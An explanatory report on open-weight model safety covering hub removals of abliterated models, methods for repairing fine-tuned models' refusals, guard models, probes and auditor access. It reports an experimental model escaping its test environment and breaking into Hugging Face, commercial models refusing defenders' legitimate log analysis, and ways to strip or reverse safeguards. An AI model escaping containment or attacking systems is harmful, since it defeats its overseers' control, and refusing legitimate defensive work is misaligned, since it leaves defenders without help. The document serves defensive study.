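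A rule based on how a model is advertised is easy to enforce but easy to evade, because the uploader can rename the model and keep the same weights. A rule based on tests would be harder to evade, but it would have to consider how dangerous the model's abilities are, as well as whether it refuses, to avoid removing base checkpoints and models that fail to refuse by accident. Stokel-Walker cites an Anthropic finding that GLM-5.3 developed working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. A missing refusal matters much more in that model than in a small one that can barely program.

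### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, announced on 3 September 2026 that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Huang, its chief executive, promised that Hugging Face would stay open to models from every developer and that users would not need Nvidia's chips. He said Nvidia could help improve safety and model evaluation, among other things, but did not say that the hub would test uploads or change its removal rules.

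A company with Nvidia's resources could pay for the tests and comparisons described above. But Nvidia is also the largest contributor of open models and data to the site, and it benefits when people run more models on its chips. If the hub began removing models, it would be judging both Nvidia's models and those of Nvidia's competitors. Publishing the criteria for removal and allowing appeals to someone outside the company would make the hub's decisions easier to trust.

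### Copies that survive removal

People who expect a hub to remove a model can copy it first. In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, the model-sharing site Civitai announced a ban on models that imitate real people. It gave the original uploaders a short time before the models disappeared. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, users organised on Discord, downloaded the models and reuploaded thousands of them to Hugging Face. An index on another site helped people find them.

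Hubs could share the hashes of models they have removed, which would stop exact copies from being uploaded again. Comparing weights could catch compressed or slightly altered copies if the hub that removed the model kept a private copy for reference. Notice before removal is fair to honest uploaders, but for the most harmful models a hub would do better to block downloads first and hear the appeal afterwards.

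Other groups are building archives that no single company can delete. Pirate Face offers Hugging Face models through BitTorrent, which lets users download files from each other's computers. Most of the popular models on its home page have between one and nine people sharing them, although the site promises that its models can never be taken down. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a 765 GB download, has one person sharing it. If Hugging Face removed that model and that person went offline, the torrent would stop working.

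*LibreAGI* (2026) describes a smaller, members-only archive that focuses on models at risk of disappearing. It gives members four times the usual credit for sharing a model that has only one copy. On 30 November it listed 33 items, 23 of them abliterated. All the files matched the originals on Hugging Face, where every source repository was still online and ungated, so the archive has not yet had to replace anything.

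These archives are too small to replace a hub for casual users, but one surviving copy is enough for a determined attacker. Removing a model from a hub mainly makes it less convenient to get, which is still somewhat useful. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that include, recommend or default to a model with its safeguards removed. If an application fetches its model from Hugging Face, removing the model there will stop new installations from working until someone changes the link.

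Refusing a model before publication would be more effective than removing it afterwards. Pirate Face currently accepts only models already on Hugging Face, so it could not archive one that Hugging Face had refused. The uploader would still have a private copy and could publish it elsewhere, but thousands of other people would not already have downloaded it.

### Research and defense

Some safety work needs models that don't refuse requests. Like OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) measures a model's dangerous abilities before and after removing its safeguards. In the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, the difference grew with model size. A researcher with enough skill and computing power can make such a model privately, but a shared copy saves work and lets others check the result.

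Defenders can also find that commercial models don't meet their needs. In July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that autonomous AI agents had broken into its systems. Boudier (2026) writes in *Be Ready Before the Attack* that the company first tried and failed to analyse the intrusion with leading models behind commercial interfaces. Such an analysis involves submitting large amounts of real attack material, which a misuse filter could easily mistake for an attack. Boudier recommends that security teams have an open model ready on their own machines. The model doesn't have to be abliterated, but one that refuses to read malicious code would be of little use.

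A hub could serve these users by requiring manual approval for access to an altered model instead of deleting it. Manual review is most useful for models like OLMo-2-32B that have no ungated equivalent elsewhere.

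## Repairing and monitoring a downloaded model

Suppose the hospital downloads an aligned model, fine-tunes it on its letters, and worries that the model now refuses fewer harmful requests. The hospital wants to restore the refusals without losing what the model learned about letters. It has the fine-tuned weights and its own training data, and it can probably still download the original aligned checkpoint.

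The hospital should first measure how much safety the model has lost, if any. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) tested seven public models derived from Llama 3.2 1B. On a 100-point safety scale, the models averaged about 3 points below Meta's aligned version, but one scored 14.2 points lower and another 6.2 points higher. Four models derived from Qwen3-1.7B were about as safe as their parent, but their score for answering harmless requests had fallen by 20.1 points. A repair that strengthens refusals would probably make that problem worse.

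### Adding a safety vector

Suppose a model has only two weights, the first controlling refusals and the second controlling skill at the hospital's task. The base checkpoint is (1, 1) and the aligned checkpoint is (3, 1). Fine-tuning the aligned checkpoint produces (2, 3), which raises the skill weight from 1 to 3 but lowers the refusal weight from 3 to 2.

Subtracting the base checkpoint from the aligned one gives the safety vector, (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0). Adding half of it to the fine-tuned model gives (2, 3) + (1, 0) = (3, 3). This restores refusals to their original level and keeps all of the model's new skill.

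A method called RESTA does this with every weight in a real model:

repaired weights = fine-tuned weights + γ × safety vector

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, used γ = 0.5 for every task. They fine-tuned a copy of the aligned model on 100 harmful questions with helpful answers, then subtracted that unsafe copy from the aligned model. The copy was still helpful, so the difference mostly concerned refusals. If they had subtracted the base checkpoint, the difference would also have contained helpfulness, because alignment training usually teaches a model to be helpful as well as to refuse. RESTA therefore needs the aligned checkpoint, about 100 harmful examples and a short training run, but no base checkpoint.

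Bhardwaj and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on general instructions in three languages, on code and on maths. For low-rank updates, they also set a random 30% of the fine-tuning changes to zero and scaled up the rest, which helped slightly. Across three safety tests, the average share of harmful answers fell from 18.6% to 5.1% for models with low-rank updates, and from 9.2% to 1.5% for models with all their weights fine-tuned. Task performance dropped only slightly. With low-rank updates, the coding test score fell from 15.9% to 15.2% and the maths score from 26.4% to 25.5%.

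The repair was less complete on the researchers' own, broader test. Harmful answers fell from 33.6% to 12.2%, compared with 2.2% for the original aligned model. On a Chinese translation of the test, they fell only from 55.1% to 37.8%. The hospital should therefore test a repaired model in every language its patients use.

### Why real weights don't separate so cleanly

In the two-weight example, each weight affects one kind of behaviour, but a weight in a real model affects many. Suppose the safety vector were (2, −1) instead of (2, 0). Adding half of it would give (3, 2.5), which would restore the refusals but remove a quarter of the task gain.

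The overlap between the two depends partly on the data. Yi and colleagues measured gradients and found that the conflict grew with the share of harmful examples. The hospital's letters are probably closer to the simple example than an attacker's data would be.

A safety vector can also increase refusals in general, not just refusals of harmful requests. When Han and Takahashi applied one standard version of a safety direction to the Qwen models, the models' resistance to helping with cyberattacks rose by 26.8 points, but their score for answering harmless requests fell by 21.8 points and their score for knowledge and reasoning fell by 12.8. The researchers also found that a model's geometry before the repair did not predict how much the repair would help. The hospital can't tell from the weights alone whether a repair will work, so it has to test the repaired model.

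### Projecting the update

Safe LoRA, which an earlier section introduced briefly, changes the fine-tuning update instead of adding something to it. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, do this separately for each layer:

1. Subtract the base weights from the aligned weights to get a matrix V.
2. Compute C = V Vᵀ / ‖V‖, where Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns swapped and ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.
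3. Multiply the fine-tuning update ΔW by C.
4. Compare CΔW with ΔW. If their cosine similarity is below a threshold, use CΔW in place of ΔW. Otherwise leave the layer alone.

The method needs both checkpoints and the update, but no examples or further training. Its most relevant result for the hospital involves Alpaca, a set of harmless instructions. After Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on Alpaca, the model failed to refuse 86.7% of harmful requests. Safe LoRA reduced this to 6.7%, and the model's score for general conversation rose from 5.06 to 5.62 out of 10.

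They also fine-tuned models to summarise dialogues, with 100 harmful examples mixed into the training data. For Llama 2, changing about 11% of the layers cut the failure rate from 45.5% to 8.8%. Llama 3 8B needed changes to about 35% of its layers, and its failure rate fell only from 20.6% to 10.3%. Changing more layers tended to reduce task performance more.

The two-weight example shows a possible weakness of projection. Fine-tuning moved the model from (3, 1) to (2, 3), an update of (−1, 2). The alignment direction is (2, 0), and projecting the update exactly onto it gives (−1, 0), which keeps the damage to the refusals and discards the new skill. Projection removes changes outside the directions alignment used and keeps the rest, whether they help or hurt. Real layers have thousands of directions, and the published results are much better than this, but they don't guarantee that the method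 will work on another model.

### Pruning harmful weights

If the hospital has neither of the original checkpoints, it can try Antidote, which sets some of the fine-tuned model's weights to zero. Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024), in *Antidote*, first run harmful questions and answers through the model and score each weight:

importance = |weight| × average size of the activation it multiplies

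The method scores each weight by multiplying its size by the average size of the activations it acts on. A weight of 0.5 acting on activations of average size 2 scores 1, while a weight of 0.9 acting on activations of average size 0.1 scores 0.09. The method then removes the highest-scoring weights, usually the top 20%. This takes a few minutes and needs only about 1,000 harmful examples.

When 20% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, Antidote reduced the harmful score modestly, from 79.4% to 64.6% on film reviews and from 77.8% to 65.3% on school maths problems. Accuracy also fell, from 95.2% to 93.4% on film reviews and from 21.9% to 16.1% on maths problems. With entirely harmless film reviews, the harmful score was 52.3% without Antidote and 52.9% with it. The hospital's data is harmless, so the hospital has little reason to choose this method.

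The method also may not find weights that are specifically harmful. When Huang and colleagues chose the weights using harmless data instead, the harmful score was only 1.1 points higher on average, so much of the benefit may come from removing influential weights of any kind.

### Retraining on a single refusal

The simplest newer repair is a very short training run. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) trained models that had stopped refusing harmful requests ten times on one example, a question about bypassing security checks followed by a refusal. This took a minute or two of GPU time on Llama 2.

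The next table shows how often three models complied with harmful requests before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning on harmless dialogue summaries, and after the repair.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 45.2% | 18.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 33.9% | 10.3% |

The models' scores on the summaries barely changed. Each repaired model was slightly safer than its original, but Mistral remained much less safe than Llama, so the choice of original model still matters.

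Zhang and colleagues explain the result by comparing gradients. A refusal example changes the weights mainly in a few directions, and these are nearly opposite to the directions in which harmful examples change them, so training on one refusal example can undo much of the damage.

The published example was chosen from 256 candidates in a search that also used the original aligned model, but anyone can reuse it, so the hospital needs only its fine-tuned weights and the means to train them. The repaired model can't be refusing everything, because its task scores are high. The hospital should still test whether it refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a nurse's question about a fatal dose.

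### Writing a refusal direction into the weights

Another recent method, SPECTRA, strengthens refusals without any training. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, begin with the aligned model. They build a steering vector from its activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and call it r, the refusal direction. They then change the fine-tuned weights so that a layer's output h becomes

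h + α(r · Πh)r

Here α sets the strength, and Π keeps only the part of h that lies in the directions harmful prompts use most. Suppose r = (1, 0) and α = 0.5. A harmful prompt that makes r · Πh equal to 2 moves the layer's output by (1, 0), while a harmless prompt that makes it 0.1 moves the output by only (0.05, 0). Ordinary activation steering moves the output by the same amount for every prompt.

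SPECTRA cut the share of harmful finance requests answered by a version of Gemma 2 9B fine-tuned for finance from 71.8% to 7.0%. On a version of Llama 2 7B fine-tuned for finance, the share fell only from 8.5% to 7.1%, and one automated jailbreak still succeeded 47% of the time, down from 62%. A medical version of Llama 2 improved from 28.8% to 11.6%.

False refusals rose by at most 1.3 percentage points on 1,000 ordinary instructions, compared with an average of 94 points for a standard form of steering. But the finance version of Gemma, whose safety improved the most, lost 5 points on a reading test. Each model also needed its own settings, so the hospital would have to test several.

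### Other repairs from 2026

According to *TRACE* (2026), merging weights, as RESTA does, is a dominant approach to repairing a model after fine-tuning. *LSSF* (2026) refines this approach by keeping only a low-rank part of the safety vector.

*Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) retrains the model to restore its activations on safety examples while keeping its activations on task examples unchanged. Training starts with all the emphasis on safety and ends with equal emphasis on both goals. The hospital could use its own letters as the task examples.

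*You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) trains a separate "translator" that takes in an unsafe low-rank update and produces a corrected one. Using the trained translator requires no access to the data behind the update, so it would suit a company that repairs many customers' updates but isn't allowed to read their records. *HyperSafe* (2026) repairs the model while it is in use, with a second network that generates safety weights from the model's activations. The operator has to run that network alongside the model.

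### Repairs compared on public models

Most papers test repairs on models that the researchers fine-tuned themselves. Han and Takahashi instead compared three repairs on eight public Llama 3.2 1B models (the seven derived models and Meta's base checkpoint). One was their own Safety Direction Adapter (SDA), which stores a safety direction as a small low-rank update that an operator can attach or remove. The others were RESTA and SafetyLock, the latter of which steers activations while the model runs. The table gives the average change in points, where a positive number always means an improvement.

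| Repair | Resisting harmful requests | Resisting cyber misuse | Answering harmless requests | Knowledge and reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyLock | +5.8 | +4.6 | −13.8 | −6.2 | −2.4 |
| RESTA | +5.9 | +2.2 | +1.6 | −0.5 | +2.3 |
| SDA | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 |

RESTA looks like the better choice for a hospital that can't tolerate more false refusals, and SDA for an operator that mainly wants to stop misuse. But the differences are small and the scoring was noisy. Three AI judges labelled each answer, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of the answers. On the small models, relying on one judge instead of the majority could turn SDA's safety gain into a loss.

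SDA also had failures that the averages don't show. It lowered the overall scores of three of the eight models by 1 to 2 points. For one of them, Han and Takahashi recalculated the direction using ordinary Alpaca instructions as the harmless prompts, which turned a loss of 1.8 points into a gain of 0.5. On four models derived from the much larger Qwen3.5-27B, SDA improved safety by 5.6 points but reduced the score for answering harmless requests by 7.6.

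### What each repair needs

| Repair | Needed besides the fine-tuned weights | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| RESTA | Aligned checkpoint and about 100 harmful examples | Yes, to make the unsafe copy |
| Safe LoRA | Base and aligned checkpoints | No |
| Antidote | About 1,000 harmful examples | No |
| One-example retraining | One refusal | Yes, very briefly |
| SPECTRA | Aligned checkpoint, harmful and harmless prompts | No |
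| SDA | Aligned checkpoint, harmful and harmless prompts | No |

Retraining on one refusal is a sensible first attempt for the hospital because it needs the least and has strong results on harmless data. If that makes the model too cautious or makes its letters worse, the hospital can discard the result and try RESTA or Safe LoRA on a saved copy of the fine-tuned weights.

### Which developers publish the checkpoints and data

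Hsu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most open models came with both a base and an aligned checkpoint. That is still common, with important exceptions.

| Model family | Base checkpoint | Aligned checkpoint | Alignment data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (Meta) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | For most sizes, but not the largest | Yes | No |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | Yes | Yes | No |
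| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | No | Yes | No |
| OLMo 2 (Allen Institute for AI) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A developer's policy can change from one release to the next, so a downstream developer should check which policy applies to the exact version and size it plans to use. It should also save every available checkpoint before fine-tuning, since the original developer or the hub may later remove them.

A downstream developer without a base checkpoint can make a substitute by fine-tuning the aligned model on harmful examples, as RESTA and *LSSF* do. Hsu and colleagues got extremely close results using Safe LoRA with Meta's base checkpoint and with such a substitute. The substitute is an unsafe model, so the hospital should make it on an isolated machine and delete it after computing the difference.

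A missing aligned checkpoint is harder to replace, but one-example retraining and Antidote work without it. If the hospital had fine-tuned a base checkpoint with no safety training, there would be no refusals to restore, and the hospital would have to do the alignment training itself.

Alignment data is the easiest missing resource to replace. The hospital can use a public dataset such as BeaverTails, or have the aligned model write the refusals. Zhang and colleagues did the latter, using the original Llama-2-7B-chat to answer 256 harmful instructions they had collected.

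### Published guard models

Even a well-repaired model will sometimes answer a harmful request, so the hospital also needs a filter. It doesn't have to train one, because several companies publish guard models, which are language models built to classify prompts and answers.

Meta's Llama Guard labels a text safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, gives the category of harm. It is easy to install, but its standard categories may not fit a hospital, where staff have good reasons to discuss overdoses and self-harm.

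OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, in versions with about 20 billion and 120 billion weights. The operator writes a policy in ordinary language, and the model reasons about whether a text breaks it. The hospital could write a policy that allows a pharmacist to ask about fatal doses but flags a request for help poisoning someone, and could change that policy without retraining the model. The reasoning takes time, so the operator of a busy service may want to send only suspicious texts to this model.

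Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has versions with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion weights, and it supports 119 languages. It labels text "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", and the hospital could send controversial text to a second check or a member of staff. One variant scores an answer as the main model writes it, so the software can stop the answer partway.

The hospital can keep using a guard model after fine-tuning the main model, but the guard's accuracy may change because the fine-tuned model may write in a style the guard has rarely seen. The hospital should measure the guard's misses and false alarms on its own letters. Guard models can also score tests, as when Yi and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 to judge whether models' answers were harmful. If the hospital already uses a guard model as its filter, it should test the whole system with a different model, because a test scored by the filter can't detect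 what the filter misses.

### Published interpretability tools

The hospital can also monitor activations, since it runs the weights itself. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, published in December 2025, contains ready-made tools for Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion weights. Many of the tools are sparse autoencoders, which turn a layer's activations into a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any given text. In simplified form:

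f = ReLU(Eh + b)
ĥ = Df + c

Here h is the list of activations, f is the list of features, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. E, D, b and c are learned numbers, and ĥ is an approximate reconstruction of h from f. Researchers can often match a feature to a recognisable idea by reading the texts that activate it. The hospital could look for features that activate on requests for dangerous help and record when those features activate.

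This could save the hospital from training its own autoencoder, which takes a lot of computing. The hospital would still need labelled prompts to find out which features are useful and where to set an alarm. The tools were also built for Google's versions of Gemma 3, not the hospital's fine-tuned one. The hospital can check whether they still work by running the same letters through both models and comparing the gap between h and ĥ. If the gap is much larger in the fine-tuned model, the features no longer describe its activations well, and the hospital shouldn't rely on them.

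### Whether probes still work after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the activations that a probe reads. Chhabra and colleagues measured this in Llama-2-7B-chat and a medical version of it. They ran 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts through both models and calculated, along several directions,

d′ = (average for harmful prompts − average for harmless prompts) / typical spread within each group

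A higher d′ means that the two groups overlap less. It was lower in the medical model for every direction tested, including one calculated from that model's own activations, so a new probe of this simple kind would not fully solve the problem.

The loss can matter even when the groups still look well separated. Suppose fine-tuning lowers d′ from 4 to 3. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve and the threshold is halfway between the averages, the error rate rises from about 2.3% to 6.7%. It could rise further if both averages move and the operator doesn't adjust the threshold.

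However, the original direction was still useful. SPECTRA strengthened refusals more effectively with the aligned model's direction than with one taken from the medical model. In SDA, a direction taken once from an aligned model also improved average safety across several models derived from it. Both papers tested steering rather than detection, and a direction that changes a model's behaviour well may not be the best one for an alarm. Han and Takahashi also cite earlier work in which refusal directions transferred poorly from base to further-trained models.

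The hospital can therefore start from an existing probe, but it should choose a new threshold. If the probe still misses too many harmful prompts, the hospital should retrain it. It should do the same after a repair, which changes the activations again.

### Unwilling users and hosting companies

Users can skip all of these measures, and can even use some of the repairs to make a model less safe. Subtracting half the safety vector from the aligned model in the first example gives (3, 1) − (1, 0) = (2, 1), a model with weaker refusals. Han and Takahashi warn that their own patch could be reversed in the same way, and they recommend a misuse review and staged release for such files.

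A company that hosts open-weight models has more power, because many users don't have the machines to run a large model themselves. How much it can enforce depends on what it sells.

Some hosts, such as Together AI and Fireworks AI, run the model and sell access to it. They can screen every request with a guard model, keep logs, attach probes if their serving engine allows it, and close customers' accounts. If customers upload their own fine-tuned models, the host can test each one against its parent and repair or reject those that have lost their refusals. The host can also withdraw a model from its own service, although the original developer usually can't force it to.

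Other companies rent out bare machines on which customers install their own software. These companies can check who is paying, set terms of use and respond to complaints, but they don't normally see the prompts or control which model runs. To require a particular filter, they would have to control the software too, which many customers rent bare machines to avoid.

A strict host protects only its own service, because a customer it rejects can take the same weights to a less careful competitor. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* describes a similar problem in systems that choose among several models, where a user can avoid safety controls by picking the least restricted one. Hosts could reduce the problem by agreeing on minimum checks, but someone with enough hardware could still avoid them all by running the model themselves.

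### How Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 after its breach

Freedom from a provider's controls can also help a defender. During an internal hacking evaluation at OpenAI, an experimental model escaped its test environment and carried out the break-in that Hugging Face disclosed in July 2026.

After commercial models refused to process the attack logs, Hugging Face's security team investigated with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

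With GLM-5.2, the team didn't need a provider's permission to analyse the logs. A defender that runs such a model on its own machines can also keep attack logs there, which matters because they may contain passwords and customers' records. The defender could fine-tune the model to read its log formats, or add a filter that blocks requests to write new attack code but allows analysis of existing attack code.

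Hugging Face couldn't learn anything about the model that had attacked it from the weights it held of a different model. When the company disclosed the breach, it didn't know whether the attacker had used a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open one. It learned the answer five days later, when OpenAI published it. OpenAI had records that could identify the attacking model because it had run that model.

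OpenMined, a non-profit that is developing its own system for controlled data sharing, proposes a way for defenders to keep using commercial models. A company would send proof that the logs came from its own systems and that an authorised security team was analysing them. The provider could then make a narrow exception to its safeguards. This would let defenders use the strongest models while the safeguards stayed in place for everyone else. It would work only if the company and the provider had set it up before the attack. The provider would also still receive the logs.

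A defender that can't share its logs needs to run an open-weight model on machines separate from those an intruder might reach. If the security team tests the model on old attack logs beforehand and it refuses to analyze them, the team has time to retrain it or choose another.

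## What auditors must be given and whom the law holds responsible

Hugging Face learned which model had attacked it because OpenAI, which held the records, published the answer. Outside auditors also depend on record-holders, because they can examine only what a developer, host or customer gives them. Each kind of access lets them answer different questions.

| What the auditor receives | What it can establish | What it still can't establish |
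|---|---|---|
| Queries only | That a failure exists, if a prompt triggers it | That rare or hidden failures don't exist |
| A version without refusals | What the model can do once someone removes its safeguards | How the released version behaves |
| Activations and weights | How the model stands up to the strongest attacks and to fine-tuning, and what it represents internally | How it came to behave as it does |
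| Earlier checkpoints | When in training a behaviour appeared | Which examples caused it |
| Training data | Whether the data contained harmful material, planted attacks or test questions | Whether the model learned from them |
| Internal records | What the developer tested, knew and decided | Whether the records are complete |

An auditor has to request an artifact from whoever holds it, and that isn't always the developer. For example, Anthropic can't see the risk scores from Claude Gov on classified networks, so it couldn't show them to anyone.

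### The limits of queries

Developers of closed models have often let outside auditors do little more than send prompts and read the answers. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a rigorous audit requires more access than this.

Sending prompts to a model can reveal failures, but no number of good answers proves that there are none. Suppose an auditor sends 10,000 prompts and gets no harmful answers. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000, which is about 5% when p is 0.03%. The auditor can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.03%, but a service with a million requests a day could still give up to 300 harmful answers daily. This limit also assumes that the auditor's prompts resemble real ones, and the test would almost certainly miss a backdoor triggered by one unusual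 phrase.

An auditor who can only query a system also can't study its parts separately. When a hosted model declines a request, the auditor can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked it. This matters to a hospital that plans to run the same model on its own machines, where the filter may be missing. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault.

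*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor should at least be able to query the model. Queries provide evidence about the actual system, work on any kind of model and carry fewer risks than deeper access. A law could guarantee queries for every audit and still require deeper access for models that could do serious harm.

### What deeper access adds

An auditor who wants to know what a model could help an attacker do needs a version that doesn't refuse, like the ones OpenAI made from gpt-oss. Auditors can make such a version of any model with published weights. For a closed model, the developer must supply one or let the auditor fine-tune the model.

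An auditor who has the weights can compute gradients and use them to search for prompts that make the model fail. These searches can find strings of apparent gibberish that a person would be very unlikely to try. The auditor can also alter the model's activations directly, which can expose failures that are hard to trigger with text. Published weights also help with audits of closed models. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from searches on open models.

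Activations can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model changes its answers to suit a user's politics. The auditor can query the model and compare its answers to conservative and liberal users, but may miss the topics on which the answers differ. An auditor with access to activations can also train classifiers to guess the user's politics from the model's internal state. If even good classifiers fail, the model is unlikely to be tailoring its answers. Success is weaker evidence that it is tailoring them, because the model may represent the user's politics without changing its answers.

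Earlier checkpoints help to trace a behaviour to its cause. After the Hugging Face breach, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, said independent investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff, according to The Decoder. Among other things, they would try to find out whether particular reinforcement-learning runs had reinforced the misbehaviour. An investigator with checkpoints from before and after each run could give every checkpoint the same task and see where the behaviour first appeared. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

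OpenAI has also supported outside tests of early checkpoints before release, starting with GPT-4. Testers can then report problems while there is time to fix them, but their results may not hold for the finished model.

Auditors can use training data to work out what to look for. Egler and colleagues' auditing agent, for example, caught almost no attacks when it could only question the fine-tuned models. Auditors have also examined widely used training sets and found child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

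Internal records save an auditor from repeating the developer's own tests. They can also show whether the developer knew about a fault before release and how it responded, which no test of the model can reveal.

### Security objections and graded access

Developers worry that deeper access could leak their weights or trade secrets. Leaked weights could also harm the public, since anyone who obtained them could remove the safeguards. In 2021, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check a system, such as testing its inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

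They propose several ways to let auditors use the weights without taking them away:

- **A research interface.** The auditor sends instructions, such as "fine-tune on this data" or "run this probe", and the developer's servers carry them out.
- **A mock model.** The auditor develops tests on an imitation of the model and its data, and the developer then runs them on the real ones.
- **A secure site.** The auditor works with the actual weights at the developer's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities in person and employs more than 300 inspectors.

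A research interface can still leak weights if it returns too much. If it reveals both the activations h that enter a layer and the result Wh, and W has 4,096 columns, then 4,096 independent inputs let the auditor solve for every weight in W. The developer could instead run the auditor's probe on its own servers and return a limited number of scores. Developers and auditors will sometimes disagree about which requests are safe, so Casper and colleagues suggest a process for settling disputes.

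Legal duties can reduce the risk further. Financial auditors already work under confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules. AI developers trust their own employees with the secrets an auditor would see, and employees may be the greater risk because competitors regularly try to hire them.

These replies deal fairly well with theft but less well with publication, because a developer can show an auditor everything and still stop the public from seeing the evidence.

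### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work but did not pay METR.

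METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, and other analyses of those scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, but was very unsure of that share.

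Readers can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and, according to the report, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

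The public still learned something new from this access. In August, Anthropic's public risk report said that AI had made the company's research less than twice as fast. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the unpublished version was less definite, giving a central estimate just below two and calling a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, and also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

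According to Brinsa, METR didn't test Anthropic's unreleased models itself. It hadn't asked to, and it relied on what staff told it and on the company's records. Its assessment is therefore evidence about the pace of research, but not about how those models behave. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

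METR's independence had limits too. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the team member's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercial secrets that could help competitors. He may well be right, but outsiders can't tell whether that applies to every redaction. An evaluator who has seen the full text can help by judging the redactions as well as the risks. METR (2026) did this in its review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6, assessing the redactions on four criteria.

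### OpenAI's assessors and the White House accord

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes METR's access as "employee-like". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to give evaluators employee-level access too. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of Altman's pledge.

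Depending on the evaluation, the assessors may get checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may talk to staff. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run and can sample checkpoints from it. METR should learn more about how the models behave this way than it could from records and interviews at Anthropic.

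OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

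OpenAI presents these agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary, and "super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. On 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

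A company that commits to hiring an auditor could still limit it to querying the model, so anyone relying on that commitment should ask what the auditor could examine and what it was free to publish.

### The EU's duties on model providers

In the EU, a regulator can demand access that a developer has not offered. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on the "provider", broadly the party that develops a model and places it on the EU market.

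Every provider must keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations poses systemic risk. The provider of such a model must also notify the European Commission, test the model by attacking it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft.

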